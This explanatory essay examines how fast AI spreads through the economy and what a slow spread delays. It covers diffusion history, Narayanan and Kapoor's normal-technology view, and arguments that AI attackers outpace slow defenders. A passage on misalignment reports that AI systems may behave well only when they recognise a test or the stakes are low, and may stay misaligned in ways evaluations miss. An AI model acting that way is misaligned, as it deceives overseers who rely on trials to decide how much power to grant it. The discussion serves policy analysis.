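# Slow AI diffusion and what it delays: benefits, misuse and defence

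## What diffusion is and what a delay does by itself

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology through the people, firms and institutions that could use it. Economists have studied the diffusion of seed corn, electric motors, computers and many other technologies, and have often found that it takes decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is a "normal technology", by which they mean a general-purpose tool, comparable to electricity, that people can keep under control. In their view, its large effects will arrive over decades because people and organisations change slowly, even when AI research advances quickly.

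If AI does spread slowly, the consequences depend heavily on whose progress is delayed. A hospital that needs five years to bring an AI system onto its wards goes without the benefits for five years, but it also avoids the accidents during that time. The same hospital may need five years to protect its network against intruders who use AI, while the intruders may need only a few weeks to start using it.

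### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor split what people loosely call AI progress into four stages. Narayanan's slides on the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. Invention develops new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor in which a model writes software alongside the programmer. Adoption happens when one person, team or organisation decides to use the product, as when someone makes a simple app with it. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads and people rearrange their affairs around it. The example is "extreme personalization", which one might picture as a world where most people have software made just for them. The scheme is older than AI. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) traces the sequence of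 invention, innovation and diffusion to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly add the claim that every stage has its own speed limits, such as safety testing or the need to reorganise a firm.

Adoption is much easier to count than diffusion, but the count depends on the question. In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes at the start and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, but 32% when firms are weighted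 by employment. If adoption means paying for an AI product, more than half of businesses had adopted AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

None of these figures measures how much the users have changed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. A firm whose director asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter has adopted AI, but it may otherwise run as it did before.

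### The S-shaped curve

The usual picture of diffusion comes from corn. In the 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary seed with hybrid seed, which yielded some 15 to 20% more. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve to the share of land under hybrids in each state and in smaller districts. The curves nearly all had the shape of a stretched S: slow growth at first, the fastest growth near the middle, then a slow approach to a final level. In the notation of Fink and colleagues, slightly simplified, the share of adopters at time t is

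Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(c + bt)))

where K is the ceiling that adoption finally reaches, b sets how steeply the curve climbs, and c places it earlier or later in time. Adoption is at half its ceiling, and growing fastest, when t = −c/b.

Economists explain the S-shaped curve of adoption in two main ways. Potential users differ, so large or skilled firms find the technology worthwhile before others do. Users also learn from each other, so each new adopter makes the next one's decision less uncertain. Both explanations probably apply in most cases.

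The curve is useful because it separates a late start from a slow spread. Hybrids covered a tenth of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, points out that breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and that good ones hardly existed in the South before the middle of the 1940s, so southern farmers could not have adopted them much earlier. Once seed was available, southern farmers also switched more slowly, which Griliches attributes largely to the smaller profit they could expect. On his measure of slope, a value of 1 means that hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the land in four years, and a value of 0.5 means that this took eight. The ceilings differed as well. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at 30 to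 60% because the new seed was not profitable on poor land.

### Why electricity took forty years

The standard example of slow diffusion in industry is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the spread of computers. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), electric motors still provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in manufacturing at the end of that decade. The electrified share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only around 1920. Productivity began to grow much faster at about the same time. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that for some three decades manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative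 to the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, a period that began nearly forty years after the first power stations, it grew by more than 5% a year.

The reason lay largely in the buildings. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work called for, and the shafts and belts turned from morning to night even when few machines were in use. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. That might save fuel, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so there was little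 to gain.

Owners later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually gave each machine its own. This let them arrange machines in the order the work was done and put up lighter buildings, with room overhead for cranes. Manufacturers who had made the change often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workforce.

Those reports date from 1901, so some people knew what electricity was good for well before the 1920s. David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth tearing down. Cheap power from regional utilities came only after about 1914, and a boom in new plants only in the 1920s. They also attribute part of the surge to changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended.

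Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, adds evidence from individual factories in North Carolina. The share of the state's textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not, yet many held back. Mills with water power switched less readily than mills with steam, which suggests that money already spent on the old equipment influenced the decision. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or single owners, who probably found it harder to raise the capital. Mills near a hydropower plant also switched more readily, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not yet reach further.

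Damron's factories matter for any argument from electricity to AI because a well-placed mill gained from electricity years before the gains showed in the national figures. The forty-year delay describes a whole economy, and an individual user with money, a suitable building and a power line could be far quicker. The delay also varies between technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that 31 technologies took an average of 41 years after their invention to arrive in 139 countries, but the average falls from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000.

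### Delaying everything at once

What does a delay do if it does nothing except delay? The illustration that follows uses invented numbers and rests on no study. Let b(t) be the benefits of a technology minus its harms in year t. Economists add up such a stream by giving later years less weight, at a discount rate r, and call the sum its present value:

PV = ∫ b(t) e^(−rt) dt

Now move the whole stream back by s years: the benefits, the accidents, the misuse and the defences, all by the same amount. What would have happened in year t happens in year t + s, so its weight drops from e^(−rt) to e^(−r(t+s)). The extra factor is the same for every year and comes out of the integral:

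PV after the delay = e^(−rs) × PV

With a discount rate of 3% and a delay of ten years, the factor is e^(−0.3), or 0.74. A technology worth 100 is then worth 74, and a net harm of 100 counts as 74. Because the factor is always positive, a uniform delay shrinks the total but does not change its sign. With a discount rate of zero, which many philosophers defend for the welfare of future people, the factor is 1 and the delay does not change the total.

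The effect of a delay depends on whether it applies equally to benefits and harms. Suppose the benefits are worth 100 and the harms 80, for a net gain of 20. If both arrive ten years late, their present values fall to 74 and 59, and the net gain falls to 15. If only the benefits are late, the result is a net loss of 6. If only the harms are late, the net gain doubles to about 41. David's account of earlier transitions gives some reason to expect benefits to be delayed more than harms. David warns that during a transition firms spend resources on approaches that fail and the new system disrupts what remains of the old one, so the costs can come before the gains.

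### The exposure window

Discounting treats harm as a stream that simply arrives. Deliberate misuse is different, because the damage from an attack depends on whether its target has prepared by then. Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in common software. Attackers need a months to put it to effective use. Defenders need d months to find and repair the same flaws in the systems they run. Between the two dates lies the exposure window, in which attackers have the capability and defenders have not yet adapted:

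w = max(0, d − a)

The "max" keeps the window's length, w, from being negative, so w is zero if defenders are ready first. In an example that again uses invented numbers, attackers take one month and defenders take seven.

| Change | Attackers' lag a | Defenders' lag d | Exposure window w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 month | 7 months | 6 months |
| Both lags 12 months longer | 13 | 19 | 6 |
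| Both lags doubled | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| Only defenders 3 months slower | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Only attackers 3 months slower | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Adding a year to both the attackers' and the defenders' lags postpones the window of vulnerability between them but doesn't change its length. Doubling both lags doubles the window, even though it slows both sides in the same proportion. Slowing only the defenders lengthens the window by a month for every month of delay.

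It matters whether "slow" means that diffusion starts late or that it takes longer once it starts, which Griliches distinguished as a late origin and a gentle slope. A developer who holds a model back for a year delays everyone by the same amount. If every step of learning and reorganising takes twice as long, everyone's lag grows, and the side that began with more steps to take loses more months. The case for slow AI diffusion rests mostly on learning and reorganising, so by itself it does not guarantee that the window stays at six months.

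The formula measures only how long exposure lasts, so six months of better spam and six months of attacks on hospitals give the same w. It also uses one number for all defenders. If the average defender needs seven months, some will need nineteen, and their window is a year and a half.

### The assumption underneath

The row of the table where an extra year changes nothing assumes that the adoption curves keep the same shape whenever they start. Under that assumption, attackers who start a year later adopt AI just as quickly, and defenders neither use the year to prepare nor fall further behind.

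For ordinary technologies, treating a delay as a shift in the adoption curve is a fair approximation. Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, plot telephone calls relative to national output for countries as different as Japan and Burkina Faso, and the lines look roughly like a single curve shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways shift is the lag before the technology arrives, and the vertical shift reflects how intensively a country uses it afterwards. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) applies the same description to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The common curve is not always the S-shape Griliches described, which *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds does not hold when the measure includes how much each adopter uses a technology. All this evidence also concerns technologies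 like telephones, railways and steel furnaces, where hardly anyone was looking to exploit others' late adoption.

People who hold the main positions on slow AI diffusion all reject the assumption, for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to use the time, so that defenders who meet a capability later are better prepared for it. People who worry most about misuse reply that the delay falls on defenders, because hospitals have to go through a procurement process that criminal groups don't. Others worry about entrenchment, in which other things come to depend on AI during its long, little-noticed spread until reversing it is too difficult. Slow diffusion may then lead to a different outcome than fast diffusion. Some also argue that the worst harms don't depend on how widely AI has been adopted, because a single capable early user could be enough to cause them.

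## The view that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt

The fullest statement of the normal technology view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. It sets out a worldview and describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without assigning it a probability. They accept that AI could bring enormous change, and deny only that the change will be sudden. While the speed limits on AI's effects hold, people can notice problems, write rules and learn new kinds of work.

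### The speed limits

Safety testing slows AI most where mistakes can ruin or end a life. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues collected about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to predict people's futures and make decisions about them, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of the tools used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Few used newer methods, and none used the kind behind today's language models. The essay gives safety as a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee every situation in which it might fail.

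Their main example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released it in 2018 and reported that it scored between 76 and 83% on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that the tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Guesswork would score 50%. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a score of 63% (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff had to examine eight patients to find one case (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

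Epic's own tests showed better results partly because they dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model was partly predicting what the staff knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep diffusion slow wherever the stakes are high. The tool's history only partly supports this. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before researchers evaluated it adequately, so safety testing did not hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the failure on the difficulty of checking complex models, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as a form of logistic regression, which is one of the older, simpler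 methods. Besides keeping untested tools out of hospitals, slow diffusion can keep bad ones in use. Epic released a better version in 2022, yet more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably also limits how fast AI spreads. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But each round put cars on real roads, so safety limited how much bigger it could be than the last, and the process took more than twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this problem for AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel or serving customers, because their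 errors still cost money.

Agents have improved a great deal since the essay appeared. In May 2026 Narayanan, writing with Kapoor and others, accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But the reliability argument is more about rare, serious failures than average results. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time, but will not send a customer to London instead of Paris. Some people who expect much faster change also support this argument. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI matches the best humans at nearly everything as early as 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement from both sides, says that neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

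Organisations also rely on tacit knowledge, which their members have never written down. A model cannot learn it from documents, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to find out by trial what works. Privacy rules and commercial caution then keep firms from sharing what they learned. The second version of the sepsis tool shows how local such learning can be. Wong and colleagues tested it at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own patients. One system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have missed many cases or overwhelmed its nurses with alerts.

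Some new knowledge requires experimenting on people, as in drug trials or economic policy. More computing power does little to speed this up, because societies restrict such experiments for good reasons.

Of the limits on how fast AI spreads, law is the one people control most directly. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that regulators can move into new areas when they need to. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that interrupt trading. Law can also speed up diffusion. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce, and drone use grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules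 in 2016.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which followed the essay in September, distinguishes between individual users, who tend to change their habits slowly but predictably, and institutions, which are much less predictable. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

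### Why faster research need not mean faster effects

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. They conclude that their argument would hold even if AI methods could improve at any speed. In a made-up example, a new method takes two years to develop and another twenty to spread through the economy. Even if researchers could develop it overnight, it would still take twenty years to spread.

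The view therefore depends less on AI's technical progress than many readers assume. Interest in the essay rose in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. According to the guide, people who became supporters then may have misunderstood the essay. The view never predicted that AI would stop improving, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence of whether it is correct.

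The guide also argues that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

The main objection is that AI could shorten the later stages too. Firms reorganise slowly partly because people have to do the reorganising. An AI system that matched the best employees at learning a firm's unwritten habits, moving between tasks and coordinating with others might do much of that work itself. *AI 2027* expects such systems, which the joint statement calls "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), probably within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits, such as laws and the length of drug trials, lie outside the AI system, so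 a better design cannot remove them. They also doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the outside world, which limits how fast it could learn.

In the joint statement, they agree that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. The guide concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. The claim that research speed does not matter therefore covers much fast progress, but they leave open what happens if AI can also do the adapting.

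### Which risks a slow spread reduces

Even if AI takes a long time to change the economy, some of its dangers could arrive sooner. The guide separates the authors' conclusions about the economy from those about safety, and explains that the two rest on largely different arguments. The economic conclusions depend mostly on slow diffusion, while its importance to the safety conclusions varies by risk.

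| Risk | What the authors rely on | Role of slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Gradual automation, new kinds of work | Central |
| Accidents | Firms' incentives, methods of control, safety rules | Gives regulators time to act |
| Misalignment | Trials in minor tasks, outside safeguards | Provides the period of trial |
| Misuse | Offence-defence balance, resilience | None |

The authors expect automation to reach different industries at different times. As machines take over some tasks, those tasks become cheap, and people move to work that machines do not yet do. Much of that work may consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, just as factory workers came to operate machines instead of lifting and hammering. This shift depends on people having time to adjust, since they can change occupation far more easily over ten years than over one. The argument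 is reassuring about the labour market as a whole, but the essay still lists heavy losses in particular occupations among the serious risks. By early 2025 some copywriters and translators had already lost their work.

To prevent accidents, the essay relies first on the companies that build and use AI. Its example is self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo did better than its rivals. Cruise, which had expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where the market does not punish carelessness, regulators have to step in, and they can do that only if adoption is slow enough for them to keep up. The authors had seen no example of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, but the sepsis tool looks like one, since it reached hundreds of hospitals within about three years. They also leave military AI out of their analysis,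 so their argument does not cover armies that adopt AI quickly.

Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it. The essay gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners will switch it off and redesign it. The essay argues that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has behaved well in less important ones. Slow diffusion gives them years to run these trials.

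An AI system may behave well only because the stakes are low or because it recognises a test. Its conduct in minor tasks then reveals little about how it would behave in major ones, however many years the trials last. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internals and that AI can help to detect deception. But in the joint statement they agree that AI systems will, on the current path, continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They therefore want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to deny it enough power to cause a catastrophe. That advice is sound at any speed of diffusion, but slow diffusion makes it easier to follow because fewer organisations have to decide at once how much power to give AI systems.

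The authors argue differently about misuse. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. If developers make the model refuse, honest users lose a useful tool, and if they don't, the model can still be used for phishing. The authors therefore put the main defences in spam filters, web browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they look to controls on dangerous materials and equipment.

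None of these steps requires AI to spread slowly. A spam filter would be just as useful if every company in the world adopted AI tomorrow. The case depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on how well society can withstand harm and recover (resilience). The authors think that AI often favours defenders in computer security, because they can search their own systems for flaws first. Figures on how fast ordinary businesses adopt AI cannot show whether they are right.

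### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the case and questioned the rest in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He called the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces about AI. The American economy seemed to support the essay's economic argument. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable.

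Thompson was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the objection as being that AI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. Thompson thought this could justify extraordinary measures, including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Two weeks later the authors replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They opposed most such measures and preferred to invest in resilience. They also separated their two arguments more sharply than before. They wrote that their case about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion but their case about misuse does not, because an attacker does not "need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

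A hospital might take five years to bring AI onto its wards because it has to test the system, protect patients' records, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. A criminal who wants to break into the hospital's network can use AI without doing any of this, so the hospital's delay does not postpone the break-in.

The guide's distinction between deployment and diffusion helps explain why. Misuse requires someone to deploy the model, but a single deployment by one group may be enough to do the damage, whereas a rise in national productivity requires millions of people to change how they work. Harm can therefore come early even if risks arise from deployment.

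Slow diffusion may be reassuring about some risks but not others. Suppose a health minister reads that about a quarter of American businesses use AI and concludes that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals are years away. The survey covered ordinary businesses, so it contains no information about criminals. The figure may even be bad news if the businesses without AI include those that need it for protection. The minister could reasonably use the figure to argue that mass unemployment is not imminent, but would need separate evidence about attackers and defenders to assess hospital security.

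The 2025 essay encourages the broader reading to some extent, because it ties both benefits and risks to deployment while arguing that AI's effects are slow. The authors take a narrower position in their reply to Thompson, where they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that existing programmes to help defenders are not enough. They also recall the early years of the internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders eventually caught up, but attackers had a clear advantage for a time and did a good deal of harm.

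Some attackers do face practical obstacles that slow them down. A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text, the same kind of tacit knowledge that slows firms down. These requirements give governments several places to intervene. A cyberattacker has far fewer physical steps to complete. The protection that slow diffusion offers against misuse therefore depends on what the attacker has to do, and is hard to judge from how quickly offices and hospitals adopt AI.

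### What society has to do with the time

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think slow diffusion is good in itself. They argue that progress is not automatic and that countries differ greatly in how well they spread an invention through their economies. Governments can help by funding things that make AI more useful, such as training, public data and a reliable electricity grid. The guide adds that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. In law and scientific research, it can also help competitors work harder against each other with little benefit to anyone else. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, the court may take longer to reach a decision.

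Government agencies can adopt AI too quickly or too slowly. New York City released a chatbot that advised businesses to break the law, and such failures damage public trust. But when agencies wait too long, private companies end up doing part of the government's work with less accountability. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are complicated and governments offer few such services of their own. The essay cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's warning that agencies preoccupied with procedure can perform so poorly that they lose the legitimacy the procedure was meant to protect.

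Much of society's adaptation to AI happens through use, which is in tension with the view that delay gives society time to adapt. A hospital learns where an AI system fails by trying it, preferably somewhere a failure does little harm. In the joint statement, both sides agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it shows people the technology's weaknesses and lets defenders work out how to use it. An organisation that avoids AI for ten years has that time to prepare, but gains little of the experience that would help it decide what to prepare for.

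Preparation seems to have gone slowly too. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that institutions need serious reform and that resilience is "the most neglected component today" among the defences against AI risks. For misuse, that neglect matters more than the pace of diffusion, because their optimism depends on resilience and attackers need not wait for slow organisations.

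## The view that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Some security researchers go further and argue that if attackers are quick and defenders are slow, slow diffusion would make misuse worse, because the longer hospitals and water companies take to adopt AI, the longer it is mainly their attackers who have it.

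The argument outlined roughly below takes its premises from several works, mostly about computer security. Not everyone who accepts one of the premises accepts the conclusion.

1. Attackers can start using a new AI tool at once. Defenders first have to get it through procurement, compliance checks and change control, meaning the approvals an organisation requires before anyone alters a running system.
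2. Attackers can use a tool that often fails, but defenders need one that rarely does.
3. An attacker needs only one success and can choose the target, while a defender has to protect everything.
4. Defenders have to keep their services running while they change them.
5. So the friction that slows the adoption of AI falls mostly on defence, and slower adoption gives attackers a longer advantage.

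### Why the friction falls on defence

Scholars have argued for decades about whether attack or defence is easier in computer networks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI might change them. Lohn does not try to weigh the arguments against each other, and thinks the field is too varied for a single answer.

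Bureaucracy is one of the defenders' handicaps on the list. A government agency may need approval to buy a security tool, to hire someone to run it, or to wipe an infected computer. An intruder can load an AI tool onto a classified network without these approvals. Lohn argues that where approvals limit how fast defenders can act, faster progress in AI helps attackers more than defenders. An agency can avoid some of the delay by approving a whole product line in advance and letting new versions in automatically, but that brings technical and legal risks.

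Defenders also need AI tools to be reliable, while attackers can use them without checking their quality first. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. An organisation that lets an AI system alter its network automatically risks causing itself similar disruption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors.

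*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) explains that immature AI suits attackers because they can usually run a tool again if it fails. Defenders have less room for error, since a false alarm from an intrusion detection system interrupts legitimate work and a single miss may let someone in. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), criminals already tolerate failed attempts because each one costs little and a few successes pay for them all.

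A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far an unreliable tool can go. Suppose an attack has to get past five defences and beats each with a probability of 0.4. It then succeeds against a given target about 1% of the time. Against 300 similar targets, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.4⁵)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An attacker can make a living by succeeding once in a hundred attempts, a success rate that would be useless to a defender. If every target adds two more defences, the attacker's chance of breaking into at least one falls to 39%. If AI also makes attempts cheap enough for the attacker to try 3,000 targets, that chance climbs back above 99%. Lohn notes that when the number of attacks grows, defenders have to make each one less likely to succeed to keep the number of break-ins constant.

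The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which favours the attacker. A failed attack can reveal the attacker's methods and equipment, and defenders share what they learn. An attacker who wants one particular target also gains nothing from attacking the other 299.

The same imbalance may exist outside computer security. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting a weakness generally takes less coordination than defending against every possible attack. One person can make a fake video with easily available tools, while detecting such videos reliably may require several platforms to work together.

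Attackers may also want automation more than defenders do. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that defenders may not keep pace because attackers have "stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automate their operations". IAPS does not test this claim directly but gives an example of the incentives. Companies depend on open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers who can pay little or nothing to someone who reports a flaw. Someone who finds a serious flaw can earn more by selling it to a broker, a criminal or a government.

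*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The balance may then shift gradually towards defenders as they automate repairs and build software with mathematically proven security. The paper also expects rapid progress in AI to make the early period worse, because attackers can use newly found flaws while defenders are still installing the fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same combination of fast research and slow organisations and find it reassuring about jobs, but it may be the worst combination for security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre seems to share some of this worry. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), its public position is that defenders' success depends on adopting AI at least as quickly as their adversaries.

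### Why badly defended organisations used to be safe

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most companies don't use whatever would help them defend themselves, although much of the debate about attack and defence assumes that they will. They call an organisation "trailing-edge" if it relies on old software, has too few security staff and is slow to install security updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

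Most of these businesses have nevertheless avoided disaster. Murphy and Stone's explanation is economic, and in simplified form it comes down to one inequality. A criminal attacks when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth, and C is the cost of the attack, including the risk of prison. Suppose that a dental practice would pay a ransom of $10,000 and that an attack has a one-in-five chance of working. The criminal can expect $2,000. If the attack takes a skilled person a week and costs $5,000, nobody bothers. If AI brings the cost down to $500, the practice becomes worth attacking, although its security is exactly what it was before. (The figures are invented.)

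Even profitable targets often escaped attack because they far outnumbered the people able to attack them. Those people needed long training, after which they could often earn a comfortable living at a software company. Police also caught some attackers, helped by reused tools and personal habits that identified them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all these constraints. It can take over work from skilled attackers and coach unskilled ones, and it leaves fewer personal traces. Investigators will develop new methods too, but Murphy and Stone expect attackers to benefit first.

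Slow organisations will also have less time to react. When a software maker publishes a security fix, it reveals that the flaw exists. Attackers then have to work out how to exploit the flaw, which used to take long enough that a slow company might install the fix before it was attacked. One of the paper's authors, with help from an AI model released in 2024, worked out how to exploit several serious flaws within hours. A slow company that catches up with today's best practice may therefore still install fixes too late.

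Murphy and Stone's main case is Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. In March 2017 the makers of a program that Equifax used announced a critical flaw and a fix. Equifax began installing the fix immediately and finished within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice until 30 July. By then the attackers had taken the records of about 148 million Americans.

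Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. Years before the attack, one audit recommended automatic updates and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax still had neither when it was attacked. Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the forgotten application by keeping such an inventory. It probably could have, but a company that ignores advice to use ordinary tools may well ignore advice to use AI.

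For similar reasons, they doubt that AI will soon protect trailing-edge organisations. AI can help software makers write fixes faster, but the makers are already fairly quick, and many attacks succeed long after a fix exists. Tools that watch for intruders have to fit each company's mix of systems, which takes money and staff. Companies tend to spend on security only after an attack, and if thousands of them try to hire experts in the same year, there won't be enough. Much of the harm from an attack also falls on people outside the company. For example, when criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol.

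This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose optimism about misuse rests partly on the offence-defence balance. A company that does not use defensive tools loses even if the technology favours defence in principle. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the dual use gap* similarly objects to the claim that "AI will defend us", on the grounds that the richest and most competent institutions may be well protected while small teams and people with old laptops are not.

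Murphy and Stone are making a prediction, however, and they assume that criminals will get hold of capable models. Their main evidence that attackers ignored weak companies for lack of profit is that so many of those companies went unharmed.

### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

Defenders can search their own systems for flaws earlier and more thoroughly than attackers can. A software maker has the full source code and can test it for months before release. Lohn lists further advantages. Defenders decide how to build their networks and what to leave out of them. They can record almost everything that happens there and run the largest AI model they can afford, whereas an intruder has to work with less to stay unnoticed. Defenders also far outnumber attackers, and a method one of them discovers soon becomes known to the rest.

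The value of a head start depends on whether both sides find the same weaknesses. Lohn imagines a superior defensive system that finds and repairs a million weaknesses, and an inferior attacking system that finds only a thousand. If both search more or less at random, the attacker probably finds at least one weakness that the defender missed, and one may be enough. If the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no unrepaired weakness to exploit.

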